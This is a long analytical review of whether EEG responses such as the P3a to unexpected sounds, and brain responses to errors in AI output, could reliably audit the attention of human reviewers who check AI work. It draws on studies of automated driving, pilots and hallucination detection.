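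Novelty could have taken up the capacity that automation freed. These people had driven for almost 20 years on average but had never sat in a car that steered itself, and they may have been excited, or worried about the steering wheel moving on its own. If so, the P3a should recover as people get used to the car, but the experiment can't show whether it does because each person had only one drive at each level. Novelty could also affect the P3a of reviewers in their first weeks with a new AI tool.

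Figalová and colleagues favour a deliberate change in attention as the explanation. They argue that outside sounds matter more when someone is driving, because they may need to hear a horn or a siren, than when the car drives itself. The driver's goals would then strengthen the response to environmental sounds in manual driving and weaken it in automated driving. The larger P3a in the students who were listening for a tone makes this more plausible. But the barks and laughter came through headphones, and people knew they could ignore them in all three conditions.

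A more ordinary way to withdraw attention is to daydream. Mind wandering often goes with weaker responses to outside events, and people who are allowed to relax are likely to daydream. In the formula P3a = k × u × (C − L), this would reduce u, the share of spare capacity that is open to the surroundings. Suppose a driver has 10 units of capacity, and manual driving takes up 4 of them and Level 3 takes up 2. Spare capacity then rises from 6 units to 8. For the P3a to fall to 64% of its manual value, u has to fall to 0.64 × 6/8, or 48%, of its manual value. Daydreaming could plausibly halve u, but nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking about.

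If people had withdrawn their attention, by choice or by daydreaming, the P3a should also have been noticeably smaller at Level 3 than at Level 2, where they were supposed to keep watching, but the values were nearly the same. People may have drifted about as much at Level 2 despite their instructions, or they may have watched the road at Level 2, and the effort of watching reduced the P3a about as much as drifting did at Level 3. The averages fit both explanations, so an auditor couldn't use them to tell whether people at Level 2 were watching the road.

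Boredom is a weaker explanation. Figalová and colleagues use it to explain the earlier simulator results, suggesting that people who sat in front of a still picture listened to the sounds because they had nothing else to do. But 17 minutes at Level 3 on the same loop should have been more boring than driving by hand, and the P3a was smaller at Level 3.

They also attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the difference between a simulator and a real car. People in a simulator know they are in no danger, and the automated drive in the 2018 experiment was only a video. But the type of environment does not predict the results well. Wester found the reduction during manual driving both in a simulator and on real roads, while Solís-Marcos and colleagues found a smaller response during automated driving in a simulator. Wester's road study compared driving with not driving, and the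 test-track experiment had no stationary condition, so the two do not directly contradict each other. A stationary condition on the test track would have shown whether the usual drop from sitting still to driving occurred there.

Chance may also have contributed. Figalová and colleagues describe their data as relatively insensitive, probably because of environmental noise, and the difference between manual driving and Level 2 only just reached statistical significance. The drop at Level 3 has stronger statistical support. Withdrawal of attention seems the best explanation for that drop, because it can account for a smaller P3a during easy work without assuming a hidden load. But Figalová and colleagues say they could not reliably distinguish withdrawal of attention from competition for capacity.

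### The six drivers who missed the fault

Six of the 30 drivers did not correct the drifting car. The paper does not compare their P3a with that of the other 24, although this comparison would be the most useful for judging the P3a as a test of attention.

The comparisons between conditions show how the P3a changes when the job changes. An auditor, however, needs to distinguish attentive from inattentive people doing the same job. During the Level 2 drive, everyone had the same car, the same instructions and the same fault to find, so a reliable difference between those who caught the fault and those who missed it could not come from a difference in automation.

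The two main interpretations of a small P3a also predict opposite results here. If it comes from being absorbed in supervising, the P3a should have been smaller in the drivers who caught the fault, but if it comes from drifting off, it should have been smaller in those who missed it. If the groups did not differ, the P3a would be of little use for finding drivers who were not watching, though it could still measure something about them.

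Six people are too few for a firm answer. The P3a at Level 2 had a standard deviation of 0.92 microvolts. With groups of 6 and 24, the difference between them would have to be about 1.2 microvolts for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the average P3a in the condition, so the comparison would probably detect a difference only if one group had almost no P3a. The observed difference would still be worth reporting as a first estimate.

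To measure drivers' state when the fault happened, the analysis would also have to use only the sounds played before it. Drivers who missed the fault felt the safety driver steer the car back, which may have made them more alert afterwards. Each person had heard about 36 novel sounds before the fault. If the researchers discarded the usual share, about 30 would be usable, slightly fewer than Duncan and colleagues recommend.

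Failing to respond to the fault is also an imperfect sign of inattention. The drift was slow and harmless, and some drivers may have noticed it and waited for the car to correct itself. Similarly, a reviewer might notice an odd line of AI-written code and assume it is there for a reason. Asking drivers afterwards whether they had noticed the drift would have helped to distinguish misplaced trust from inattention.

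Other research suggests that such comparisons can work. Janssen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the P3a to a probe sound predicted later detection failures. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, the size of people's P300 correlated with how often they missed sounds while busy with another task. They had to respond to those sounds, so this P300 was probably a P3b. Missing a sound while absorbed in a task is also nearly the opposite of missing a fault in the task itself.

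A better experiment would measure each person's attention to the task more than once. Figalová and colleagues used only one fault at Level 2 and none at Level 3, where they wanted a realistic ride. Frequent faults would probably make people more watchful. A surprise memory test avoids this problem. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) tracked people's eyes during manual and partially automated drives in a simulator. They then tested, without warning, whether people recognised the billboards they had passed, with two options for each question.

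Researchers could do the same with reviewers by playing probe sounds during a batch of outputs, then showing them 20 pairs of passages and asking which passage in each pair had been in the batch. Someone who took in nothing would get about 10 right by guessing, and would score 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Researchers could then compare each reviewer's score with their P3a response and NASA-TLX rating from the same batch. The test can surprise each reviewer only once, though, because reviewers who expect it will try to memorise the outputs.

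## Whether the P3a is reliable outside the laboratory and for one person

The driving experiments compared group averages, but an auditor would have to test one reviewer at a desk, perhaps every few weeks, with equipment the reviewer can tolerate. Portable EEG picks up responses to unexpected sounds in most people, and a person's P3a is fairly stable over months. But a single recording is weak evidence of whether someone was attending, because the known differences in P3a between kinds of work are small compared with the variation in one person's recordings.

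### Recording in aircraft, simulators and classrooms

EEG is harder to record in an aircraft than in an office because the engine vibrates, the radio interferes with the signal, and the pilot keeps moving. In *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG in flight with six dry electrodes, which touch the scalp without gel. Each of 22 pilots watched an instructor fly a light aircraft around an airfield for about eight minutes, then flew the same circuit. Meanwhile, 320 tones played in the pilot's headset, a quarter slightly higher than the rest.

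The researchers lost the data from four pilots to synchronisation problems and discarded about 17 responses per condition from each of the remaining 18. Their average P300 to the higher tones was smaller when they flew than when they watched, as the capacity account predicts. In a preliminary test, four pilots also rated the workload of flying much higher than that of watching on the NASA-TLX (6.7 against 2.6).

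This P300 was probably closer to a P3b than a P3a. The paper calls the higher tones targets, and the difference was reliable at three electrodes towards the back of the head but not over the front and middle, where the P3a is largest. Every pilot watched first and flew second, so some of the drop may have come from getting used to the tones.

Dry electrodes can also be uncomfortable or even painful, usually after more than 40 minutes, according to earlier studies cited by Somon, Giebeler and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness*. Somon and colleagues tested two gentler alternatives at the same time. One was a cap with a soft solid gel over the pins of its eight electrodes. The other was the cEEGrid, a flexible C-shaped strip of ten electrodes that sticks to the skin around the ear.

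A reviewer could wear strips of ear electrodes for hours instead of an electrode cap. Somon and colleagues report that Stefan Debener's group recorded the usual oddball responses with these strips and found that the electrical contact stayed steady. They also report that Martin Bleichner's group recorded waves that correlated with those from a cap. Other researchers have used the strips while people slept, walked and drove.

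In the experiment by Somon and colleagues, ten pilots made two landings in a moving flight simulator and pulled a trigger whenever they heard a rare sound. The ear recordings from two pilots were too noisy to use, and the researchers lost one cap recording to a recorder fault. The P300 was larger for sounds the pilots noticed than for sounds they missed, by 2.5 microvolts at the back of the head but only 1.4 and 1.2 microvolts around the left and right ears. These differences were statistically reliable only at the back of the head and the right ear, and only briefly, after 500 ms.

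The ear is also a poor place to record activity from the front of the brain, and Somon and colleagues consider it impossible to record prefrontal activity there. The P3a depends partly on the frontal lobes, so an electrode strip that records a good P3b may still be unsuitable for audits that use barks.

*Toward precision EEG* (Korisky, Rabinovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested the response to novel sounds more directly. Participants wore one of four EEG systems and did the same listening task, in which they pressed a key for one kind of tone and did nothing for 96 novel sounds, such as ringtones. The researchers used two of the wireless systems in quiet classrooms, where participants sat at a laptop. This is close to office conditions, except that participants had no other work to do.

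| System | Place | Responses to novel sounds discarded | People with a detectable P3a | Correlation of the group's average wave with the laboratory system's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioSemi, 64 electrodes with gel | Shielded laboratory | 5.3% | 9 of 10 | – |
| Smarting, 24 electrodes with salt water | Shielded laboratory | 7.1% | 8 of 9 | 0.87 |
| DSI-24, 21 dry electrodes | Classroom | 1.3% | 8 of 11 | 0.88 |
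| EPOC X, 14 electrodes with salt water | Classroom | 8.9% | 3 of 7 | 0.66 |

The table does not compare the devices fairly, because each system was tested on a different small group of people, the EPOC X group were teenagers, and the researchers set looser limits for discarding data from the two classroom systems. The detection rates also depend on the method. When Korisky and colleagues searched a single electrode near the front of the head without fixing the time in advance, they found the response in 80% of the BioSemi group and in 44 to 57% of people wearing the portable systems.

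Even with the laboratory system, one attentive person in ten had no detectable P3a. An auditor could not use the test on such a reviewer, because a missing P3a would not show that the reviewer had stopped paying attention.

Wireless recordings can also have timing errors. Compared with the laboratory system, the DSI-24 recorded the waves about 50 ms early, and the EPOC X recorded them 203 to 328 ms late, depending on the type of sound. Uncorrected, errors of this size would move the P3a peak out of the 50 ms window that the driving studies used.

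### How stable one person's P3a is

Researchers test stability by recording the same people twice and calculating a reliability coefficient:

reliability = V_people / (V_people + V_error),

where V_people is the variance due to lasting differences between people and V_error is the variance due to everything that changes from one recording to the next. A coefficient of 1 means that people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other, and 0 means that one recording gives no information about the next.

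*The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program* (Mathalon, Nicholas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the P3a's reliability, from an international study of young people at risk of psychosis. Participants heard 80 novel sounds, including dog barks and car horns, among ordinary tones and pressed a button only for a target tone. They were recorded again, usually 10 or 11 weeks later. The reliability of the P3a was 0.74 in 84 people from the general community and 0.70 in 571 people at high risk.

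Those are good values for such a long gap, and most of the technicians had no EEG experience. But the researchers gave every site identical equipment, certified each technician and reviewed the recordings in weekly calls. They also calculated reliability only from sessions they had rated good or excellent, about 94% of the total. An employer who bought a headset and learned to use it from the manual should expect lower reliability.

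The response is more stable over a few minutes than over ten weeks. Korisky and colleagues had 38 people do their listening task twice in one laboratory session, with five to eight minutes of recorded speech in between. The reliability of the response to novel sounds was 0.87 for its size (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93) but 0.53 for its timing. Some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.74 probably reflects real changes in people over ten weeks, and some may come from slight differences in electrode placement.

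These coefficients are specific to novel sounds, and *Markers of Novelty Processing in Older Adults Are Stable and Reliable* reports that researchers have studied these less than targets. *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* reports a reliability of 0.87 for the difference between responses to targets and non-targets, but this difference measures the P3b, not the P3a. *Reliability of P3 Event-Related Potential During Working Memory* found lower reliability in the hardest version of a memory task than in the easier ones. If the same is true of the P3a, it will be least reliable during the most difficult reviews.

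Both P3a studies used far more than the 36 usable responses that Duncan and colleagues recommend. If all the error came from background EEG, cutting the number of sounds from N to M would multiply V_error by N/M. Reliability with 36 sounds would then be about 0.56 based on the ten-week figure, or 0.72 based on the same-day figure. Doubling the 80 sounds to 160 would raise the ten-week figure to 0.85. These estimates are rough, since playing more sounds does not remove errors from electrode placement or a bad night's sleep. Still, 36 sounds may be enough to detect a P3a but too few to compare one reviewer's P3a with another's.

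**Repeated sessions** are less of a problem than the quick habituation to novel sounds might suggest. In the study by Mathalon and colleagues, the P3a to these sounds shrank over the four blocks of each session but recovered by the start of the next, and its average size did not change reliably between the two sessions. The P3a to novel pictures shrank between sessions, so this recovery doesn't happen with every kind of stimulus. Weekly audits could also give different results from audits ten weeks apart, since Mathalon and colleagues cite studies in which the P3b kept shrinking over sessions held 7 to 10 days apart.

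A reliability of 0.74 leaves a lot of room for error when testing one person. Error alone would make two recordings from the same person differ by less than about 1.4 times the standard deviation between people 95% of the time. In manual driving on the test track, that standard deviation was 1.24 microvolts, so a change would have to be at least 1.8 microvolts to count as reliable. The average P3a in that condition was 1.4 microvolts. Even if the P3a had been as repeatable in the car as in the laboratory, a typical driver's response could have disappeared completely without counting as a reliable change.

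### Moving from one task to another

A reviewer may check short summaries in the morning and code in the afternoon. If a measure of workload also depends on the type of material, an auditor could mistake a change in material for a change in workload.

*Cross-Task Consistency of Electroencephalography-Based Mental Workload Indicators* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared responses to probe sounds with the strength of EEG rhythms in two very different tasks. In one, 17 people compared each letter on a screen with the one just before it (easy) or the one three letters before it (hard). In the other, they worked on a simulated flight deck with few or many events per minute. A bark, a knock or another novel sound played every 8 to 22 seconds, and people ignored it.

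The N1, the reorienting negativity and an early part of the P3a (220 to 270 ms) all shrank when either the letter task or the flight-deck task got harder. Alpha and theta rhythms changed with difficulty but also with the type of task. Frontal theta was stronger and frontal alpha weaker in the flight-deck task than in the letter task, in both the easy and hard versions. An alpha threshold set while someone reviewed summaries could therefore be wrong when they review code.

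Ke and colleagues then trained software to distinguish easy from hard work in one task and tested it on the other. Software that used the responses to sounds did better than software that used the rhythms when it combined 5 or 10 successive sounds, but there was no reliable difference with one sound. At an average of 15 seconds between sounds, combining 10 takes two and a half minutes, much less than the 17 minutes of a driving condition.

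This is the best evidence for using probe sounds rather than ordinary EEG, but it supports the P3a less clearly. A later part of the wave, at 280 to 350 ms, shrank on the flight deck but not reliably in the letter task. The driving studies measured the P3a at about 300 to 380 ms, which is closer to this later part, though the two may not correspond exactly because the wave's timing differs between laboratories. The letter task is more like reviewing text than flying is, since people have to hold written material in mind, so an auditor who used the driving studies' time window might see no effect of workload in it.

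The experiment varied only difficulty, so it does not show whether a sign of mind wandering would carry over from one task to another. The same people did both tasks, so it also does not show whether the software would work for someone new.

### One recording, one person

Figalová and colleagues' published figures from the test track allow a rough calculation of how well individual drivers could have been classified. The calculation is only an illustration, because the researchers did not try to classify individual drivers themselves.

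Suppose that the background EEG varies by 10 microvolts from one sound to the next. With 90 novel and 450 frequent sounds, the noise in one person's difference wave is

10 × √(1/90 + 1/450) ≈ 1.15 microvolts.

The average P3a differed by 0.39 microvolts between manual driving and Level 2, which is only about a third of that noise.

Ten microvolts is an assumption, and the published data suggest that it is somewhat too high. The paper gives a standard error of 0.211 microvolts for the average difference between the two conditions within a person. With 30 people, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.16 microvolts (0.211 × √30) for the individual differences. Each difference contains the error of two recordings, so a single recording varied by about 0.82 microvolts (1.16/√2). That is still twice the difference an auditor would look for.

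Now suppose the auditor has one recording and has to say whether it came from manual driving or Level 2. The simplest rule is a cut-off halfway between the two averages. If the values follow a normal curve, the rule is right in a proportion

Φ(Δ / 2s)

of cases, where Δ is the difference between the averages, s is the standard deviation of the values around each average, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. With one cut-off for everyone, s is the spread between people, about 1.09 microvolts, and the rule is right 57% of the time. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. Moving the cut-off away from the halfway point raises the figure to about 59% at best.

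A *personal baseline* removes lasting differences between people. The auditor first records the driver in a known condition and then looks for a change. How much this helps depends on the number of recordings.

| Rule | Relevant spread (s) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 1.09 microvolts | 57% |
| Compare with one earlier recording of the same person | 1.16 microvolts | 57% |
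| Compare with the average of many earlier recordings | 0.82 microvolts | 59% |
| The same, but also average four new recordings | 0.41 microvolts | 68% |

A single baseline recording does not help, because its error cancels the benefit of comparing people with themselves. Averaging four new recordings helps, but it takes over an hour. Even the 68% is optimistic, since it assumes everyone's P3a falls by the same amount. If Level 2 reduces the P3a in some people and increases it in others, more recordings will not solve the problem.

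The two conditions would have to differ by 2.1 microvolts, more than the average P3a in manual driving, for the rule to be right 90% of the time with one new recording and a well-established baseline. A single cut-off for everyone would correctly tell Level 2 from Level 3 only about 53% of the time.

The P3a might differ more between attentive and inattentive reviewers than it did between these driving conditions. In Cahn and Polich's meditation experiment, for example, it differed by about 2 microvolts between meditation and mind wandering. The difference for reviewers would have to be measured.

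Results from real flight suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Dehais and colleagues trained software to tell from the brain response to a single tone whether a pilot was flying or watching. The software was right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. When they used the strength of EEG rhythms over two seconds instead, accuracy rose to 70.8%. The review *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* concludes that ERPs are valid real-time indicators of pilot workload, though it notes that simulator results vary. The real-flight result is a reason to doubt that conclusion for responses to single tones.

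The 70.8% also needs caution. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, training the software on four-fifths of each pilot's data and testing it on the remaining fifth, then rotating until they had tested every part. This shows that the two flights differed, but not why. All the pilots took the controls on the second flight, and they moved their arms more when they flew, so the software may have recognised movement or the passing of time as well as workload. The most informative rhythm was the slowest, at 1 to 4 Hz, where movement often disturbs the EEG.

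### Missed alarms in pilots

Research on alarms is more encouraging about what a single brain response can reveal. Busy pilots sometimes fail to notice a clearly audible alarm, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. Somon and colleagues gave pilots demanding landings, and the pilots missed 35% of the rare sounds. Software then used about one second of EEG to classify each sound as noticed or missed, and it was right 71% of the time with the ear strips and 73% with the cap.

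Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022), in *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached up to 76.4% accuracy in another flight simulation when they trained the software on all participants together. Training it on each person separately gave 90.5% for the best participant. *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics* describes an experiment by Callan and colleagues in a real aircraft, in which alpha and theta rhythms realigned less after missed sounds than after heard ones.

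These results show that single responses can contain useful information about attention, though they are far from providing a test for reviewers. They also partly counter the calculation above, which used one average voltage per person and ignored the rest of the wave and most of the electrodes.

In the experiment by Somon and colleagues, pilots pulled a trigger when they noticed a sound, on average 789 ms after the sound started. The software used the EEG up to 1,000 ms after the start, so it may have partly detected the pull or the preparation for it. A reviewer who ignores a bark makes no such movement, whether or not they noticed it.

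The researchers also knew from the trigger which sounds the pilots had missed. Each pilot missed about 49 on average, enough examples to train the software. Barks played to a reviewer come with no such labels, so to train similar software, an employer would need dozens of moments from each reviewer when it already knew whether the reviewer was attending to the outputs.

Somon and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation, with eight or nine pilots per system, so the training and test data came from the same pilot, wearing the same electrodes on the same day. An audit would have to work weeks later, after someone had put the electrodes on again. Testing the software on people whose data it was not trained on would be more convincing. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* mentions a simulator study that did this for workload and reached 82.6%, but notes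 that most EEG research on pilots has taken place in simulators. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* describes real-time detection of missed sounds as difficult in realistic conditions, because the brain response is small compared with the background.

Behaviour may also predict lapses better than EEG does. Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, had 60 people respond to signals while other tasks competed for their attention. They then used EEG rhythms, self-ratings and response times to predict how often people failed to respond. The average response time and its variability contributed most to the prediction, partly because slow and missing responses came from the same task. A reviewer who makes one decision every six minutes would also provide few response times. Still, it would make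 sense to check whether the timing of reviewers' clicks and scrolling predicts lapses just as well before putting electrodes on them.

### When inattention is rare

If few reviewers were inattentive, most of the flags from a test that is right 70% of the time, roughly as good as the software for pilots, would be false alarms. Suppose the reviewer is inattentive in 100 of 1,000 review sessions. The test would correctly flag 70 of those 100 and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 attentive sessions (30%). Only 70 of the 340 flags, or about one in five, would be correct.

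In general, if p is the proportion of inattentive sessions, h is the proportion of those that the test flags, and f is the proportion of attentive sessions that it flags by mistake,

share of flags that are correct = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

With the 57% accuracy from the test-track calculation, about one flag in eight would be correct. To make half the flags correct while still catching 70% of inattentive sessions, the company would have to cut false alarms from 30% of attentive sessions to about 8%.

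People's minds wander often, so reviewers may be inattentive in more than one session in ten. If they were inattentive in 40% of sessions, about three in five flags would be correct at 70% accuracy. A company could learn from those flags that something was wrong with the job, but about two in five flagged reviewers would have been paying attention.

Testing flagged reviewers again would help if the errors were independent. With inattention in one session in ten, and assuming that inattentive reviewers stayed inattentive, about 38% of the reviewers flagged twice would have been inattentive both times, and about 59% of those flagged three times would have been inattentive all three times. But some causes of a small P3a persist between tests. Someone who takes a medicine that reduces the response, or whose response is naturally small, could be flagged every time.

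A personal baseline would protect these reviewers, but the auditor would have to know that each reviewer was paying attention while it was recorded. If a reviewer was daydreaming then, the baseline would be too low, and later daydreaming would look normal.

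## Brain responses to the AI output itself

A bark is unrelated to the output under review, so the brain's response to it is only indirect evidence of how closely the reviewer is attending to that output. Researchers can instead measure the EEG response to the output itself. They record when an AI's answer, or one word of it, appears on the screen, then average the responses to wrong and right answers separately. The two averages should differ when the reviewer is paying attention and be much the same when the reviewer's mind has wandered.

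This works fairly well for errors that people notice. But an auditor is mostly interested in the errors a reviewer let through, and there is no good evidence yet that those can be detected in the reviewer's EEG.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

When people realise they have pressed the wrong button, a negative wave appears over the front and middle of the head, followed by a positive wave further back. Psychologists call these waves error-related potentials. Similar waves appear when people watch someone else make a mistake, and in 2017 Somon and colleagues proposed using them to study people who supervise automated systems.

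The same group tested the idea in *Human or not human?* (2019). People supervised either another person or an automated system on a flanker task, where the right answer is the direction of one arrowhead among others that may point the opposite way. Errors by the person and by the system both evoked a negative wave, the N2, and then a P3 over the front and middle of the head. The P3 was smaller for the system's errors.

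The researchers had not clearly anticipated this difference and called for replications. They later linked it to complacency about automation. If they are right, a weak response to a machine's errors might be a sign of poor supervision. But people may also notice a machine's errors and care less about them. Responses to errors were also weaker when the task was harder, so a weak response to an AI error could mean that the reviewer wasn't attending or that the error was difficult to see.

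Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, used a more realistic task. Eighteen people supervised a simulated aircraft that steered around obstacles by itself. Before each turn, an arrow showed the direction the system had chosen, and the simulation froze. A second later, the participants clicked to say whether the choice was correct or would cause a conflict with other obstacles. Each person judged 300 choices over two days, 40% of which were wrong.

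The response between about 530 and 610 ms was smaller after errors across the whole scalp, although the researchers had expected a larger positive wave. Their main test found no difference in the earlier negative wave, but a further test at one electrode found a larger negative peak after errors (−3.2 microvolts) than after correct choices (−2.5 microvolts). The theta rhythm was also stronger after errors.

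The high error rate may explain some of this, since an error is not very surprising when four choices in ten are wrong. Errors would be rarer with a good AI tool, and the positive wave might then be larger after errors, as the researchers had expected. But an auditor would have to establish this for each tool and type of work before knowing whether a large or a small response means that the reviewer noticed an error.

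Participants became sleepier during each session, with average ratings rising from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale, but their ERPs did not change reliably. Their accuracy, which averaged 97.6%, didn't change either. The ERPs may have stayed the same because people kept supervising well despite their tiredness, which would support the method. The evidence would be more convincing if the ERPs had also changed in people whose supervision got worse, but almost nobody's supervision did. The researchers excluded the choices that people misjudged, of which there were only about seven per person.

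### Checking AI text one word at a time

The aircraft's choice appeared all at once as an arrow. Text is harder to study because the error may be a single word in the middle of a sentence. Two brain responses to words are useful here. The N400 is a negative wave about 400 ms after a word that is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. The P600 is a positive wave about 600 ms after a word. Researchers first linked it to repairing a misread sentence structure, but words whose meaning conflicts with the context can also evoke it.

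Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for these waves in 27 people checking sentences written by a small AI model. This task is closer to AI review than supervising an aircraft is. Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a sentence about it one word at a time, at 750 ms per word, and then answered whether the sentence matched the photograph. Of the 120 sentences, 60 were accurate and 60 contained a hallucination, a plausible but false detail such as a wrong object or number.

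People answered correctly for 84% of the sentences. When they noticed an error, the wrong word evoked larger responses than correct words in all four time windows that Zhu and colleagues examined, including the N400 and P600 windows. When they missed an error, the researchers found no reliable difference between the wrong word and correct words in any window or brain region.

Some of the differences for noticed errors appeared between 50 and 120 ms after the word. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as early attention to the wrong word, but that is very little time to read a word and compare its meaning with a remembered photograph. People may have become suspicious earlier in the sentence, or the wrong words may have differed from the others in length or position.

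Zhu and colleagues also trained software to classify words and sentences from the EEG. They measured its success with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges in the table cover three types of software.

| What the software had to distinguish | Words, trained on the same person | Words, new person | Sentences, trained on the same person | Sentences, new person |
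|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors from correct text | 0.91–0.94 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors from correct text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Noticed errors from missed errors | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.47–0.50 |

The results for noticed errors are far better than those for single tones in real aircraft, where software could not tell flying from watching. They also hold for people whose data the software had not seen. An AUC measures how well the software ranks items, but an auditor would need a yes-or-no answer. The software that reached an AUC of 0.98 for a new person's sentences identified 74% of the noticed errors at the cut-off it used, and the same type of software identified 44% for single words.

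The word-by-word display also helped by giving every word an exact starting time. But at 750 ms per word, or 80 words a minute, a 500-word output would take more than six minutes to read. The display also differs from ordinary reading, in which people skip words and look back at earlier ones. An eye tracker could record when the eyes reach each word in ordinary reading, but the brain responses to successive words would overlap.

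### Do missed errors leave a trace?

Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in the N400 window between noticed and missed errors. They take this as a possible sign that people "still subconsciously register semantic conflict" when they answer wrongly. If they are right, EEG could show that a reviewer's brain registered an error the reviewer missed, which no questionnaire or log would reveal.

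The evidence for this is weak. The comparison narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p of .057 in five of the seven brain regions, which does not show that the two responses are the same. If people had registered the missed errors, the wrong words should also have evoked a larger N400 than correct words, and they did not. Over the middle of the head, where the N400 difference for noticed errors was clearest, the corrected p for missed errors against correct words was .90. If anything, the response to missed errors looked more like the response to correct words. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues themselves conclude that missed errors failed to trigger the usual checking process.

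That conclusion is also uncertain because each person missed so few errors. The paper does not give the number missed, but people recognised 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type, or about 88% overall. That is about 53 of the 60 errors, which leaves roughly seven missed per person.

The average for missed errors uses only seven responses per person, a fifth of the 36 that Duncan and colleagues recommend for a P300. If the background EEG varies by 10 microvolts from one word to the next, an average of seven responses contains 3.8 microvolts of noise, compared with 1.4 for an average of 53. Averaging over 27 people reduces both figures, but the response to missed errors remains almost three times as noisy.

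Zhu and colleagues argue that 27 people were enough to rule out a medium or large difference between missed errors and correct words. They calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. But this standard deviation measures how much the measured difference varies between people, including the noise from averaging so few responses. With 3.8 microvolts of noise, 0.46 standard deviations is at least 1.7 microvolts. Averaging over neighbouring electrodes would lower this figure, but a brain response of ordinary size could still have gone undetected.

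The classification results have the same weakness. When the software had to find missed errors among correct text, some versions found none. When it had to separate noticed errors from missed ones, one version labelled every noticed error correctly but still had an AUC close to 0.5. Both results would occur if the software had learned to always give the more common answer, as often happens when one category has very few examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether missed errors produce a weak response or none. A better test would be to train the software on noticed errors and check whether it gives missed errors higher scores than correct words.

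### Detecting the error or the reader's answer

Even the excellent results for noticed errors may be less useful than they seem. Zhu and colleagues compared errors that people had rejected with correct text that people had accepted, so the two categories differed both in whether the text was wrong and in the answer the person was about to give. Software could therefore get a perfect score by detecting only the coming answer.

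The three categories in the analysis leave out accurate sentences that participants wrongly rejected, which would help to separate the two explanations. If people caught 53 errors and answered about 101 of the 120 sentences correctly, they must have accepted about 48 accurate sentences and rejected about 12. If the brain response to those 12 resembled the response to a noticed error, the software was detecting the person's belief that something was wrong, whereas a different response would mean that the EEG contains information about the text that the person's answer does not.

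An auditor already has the answer, since the reviewer clicks "approve" or "reject". *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) argues that EEG should be judged by how much it improves an existing prediction, case by case. For case number i, the gain is

Gᵢ = (loss without EEG) − (loss with EEG),

where the loss measures how far the prediction was from the truth. Suppose 5% of the outputs that a reviewer approves contain errors, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. For an approved output that does contain an error, the loss without EEG is (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90. If the EEG raises the predicted probability of an error to 30%, the loss falls to 0.49 and the gain is 0.41. But if the reviewer missed the error and the EEG looks the same as for correct text, the prediction stays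 at 5% and the gain is zero.

The paper also proposes checking whether an improvement comes from the EEG recorded for that case, by comparing predictions made from that EEG with those made from mismatched recordings. Without this check, software could seem useful just because it had learned a general pattern, such as errors being more common late in the day.

EEG could still help when reviewers notice an error but approve the output anyway, which they may do because they are in a hurry, assume the AI knows better or don't want to argue with a colleague who relies on it. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error, and notices ten of those errors. If the software flags 74% of the outputs with noticed errors and 5% of the rest, it flags about 57 outputs, of which about nine contain errors. Rechecking 57 outputs at random would find about three. That is a useful improvement,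 but it still misses about 41 of the 50 errors, including nearly all of those the reviewer didn't notice.

The 5% is an assumption, and nobody knows how often reviewers notice errors without reporting them. If this is common, an employer should probably first find out why. Making it easier to reject an output would be cheaper than recording the EEG of everyone who approves one.

Zhu and colleagues suggest using the signal to detect hallucinations instead. They report an AUC of 0.931 for EEG, compared with 0.851 to 0.892 for four methods that use the AI model's own confidence or have it check its own output. But they attribute part of the advantage to averaging the brain responses of 27 people. A company that had 27 people read every sentence could ask them whether each one was right instead of recording EEG.

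### When the AI's answer contradicts the reviewer's

A reviewer may also respond to a disagreement with the AI without knowing who is right. In an experiment on trust, 34 people judged whether photographs of faces were real or AI-generated. 300 ms after they pressed a key, an icon showed what an AI had supposedly decided about the same face. The researchers had programmed the "AI" to disagree on 25% of the 560 trials. The faces were hard to judge, and people were right only about half the time, so a disagreement did not show who was wrong.

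Disagreement evoked a larger N2 than agreement, followed by larger positive waves that the researchers identified as a P3a and a P3b. The P3a was 1.83 microvolts larger at its peak, but the size of this difference is very uncertain because the 95% interval (−0.15 to 4.19) includes zero. A separate test over all the electrodes supported a difference in the P3a's time window. The evidence for a larger P3b is firmer, with a peak difference of 3.08 microvolts (95% interval 1.14 to 4.94).

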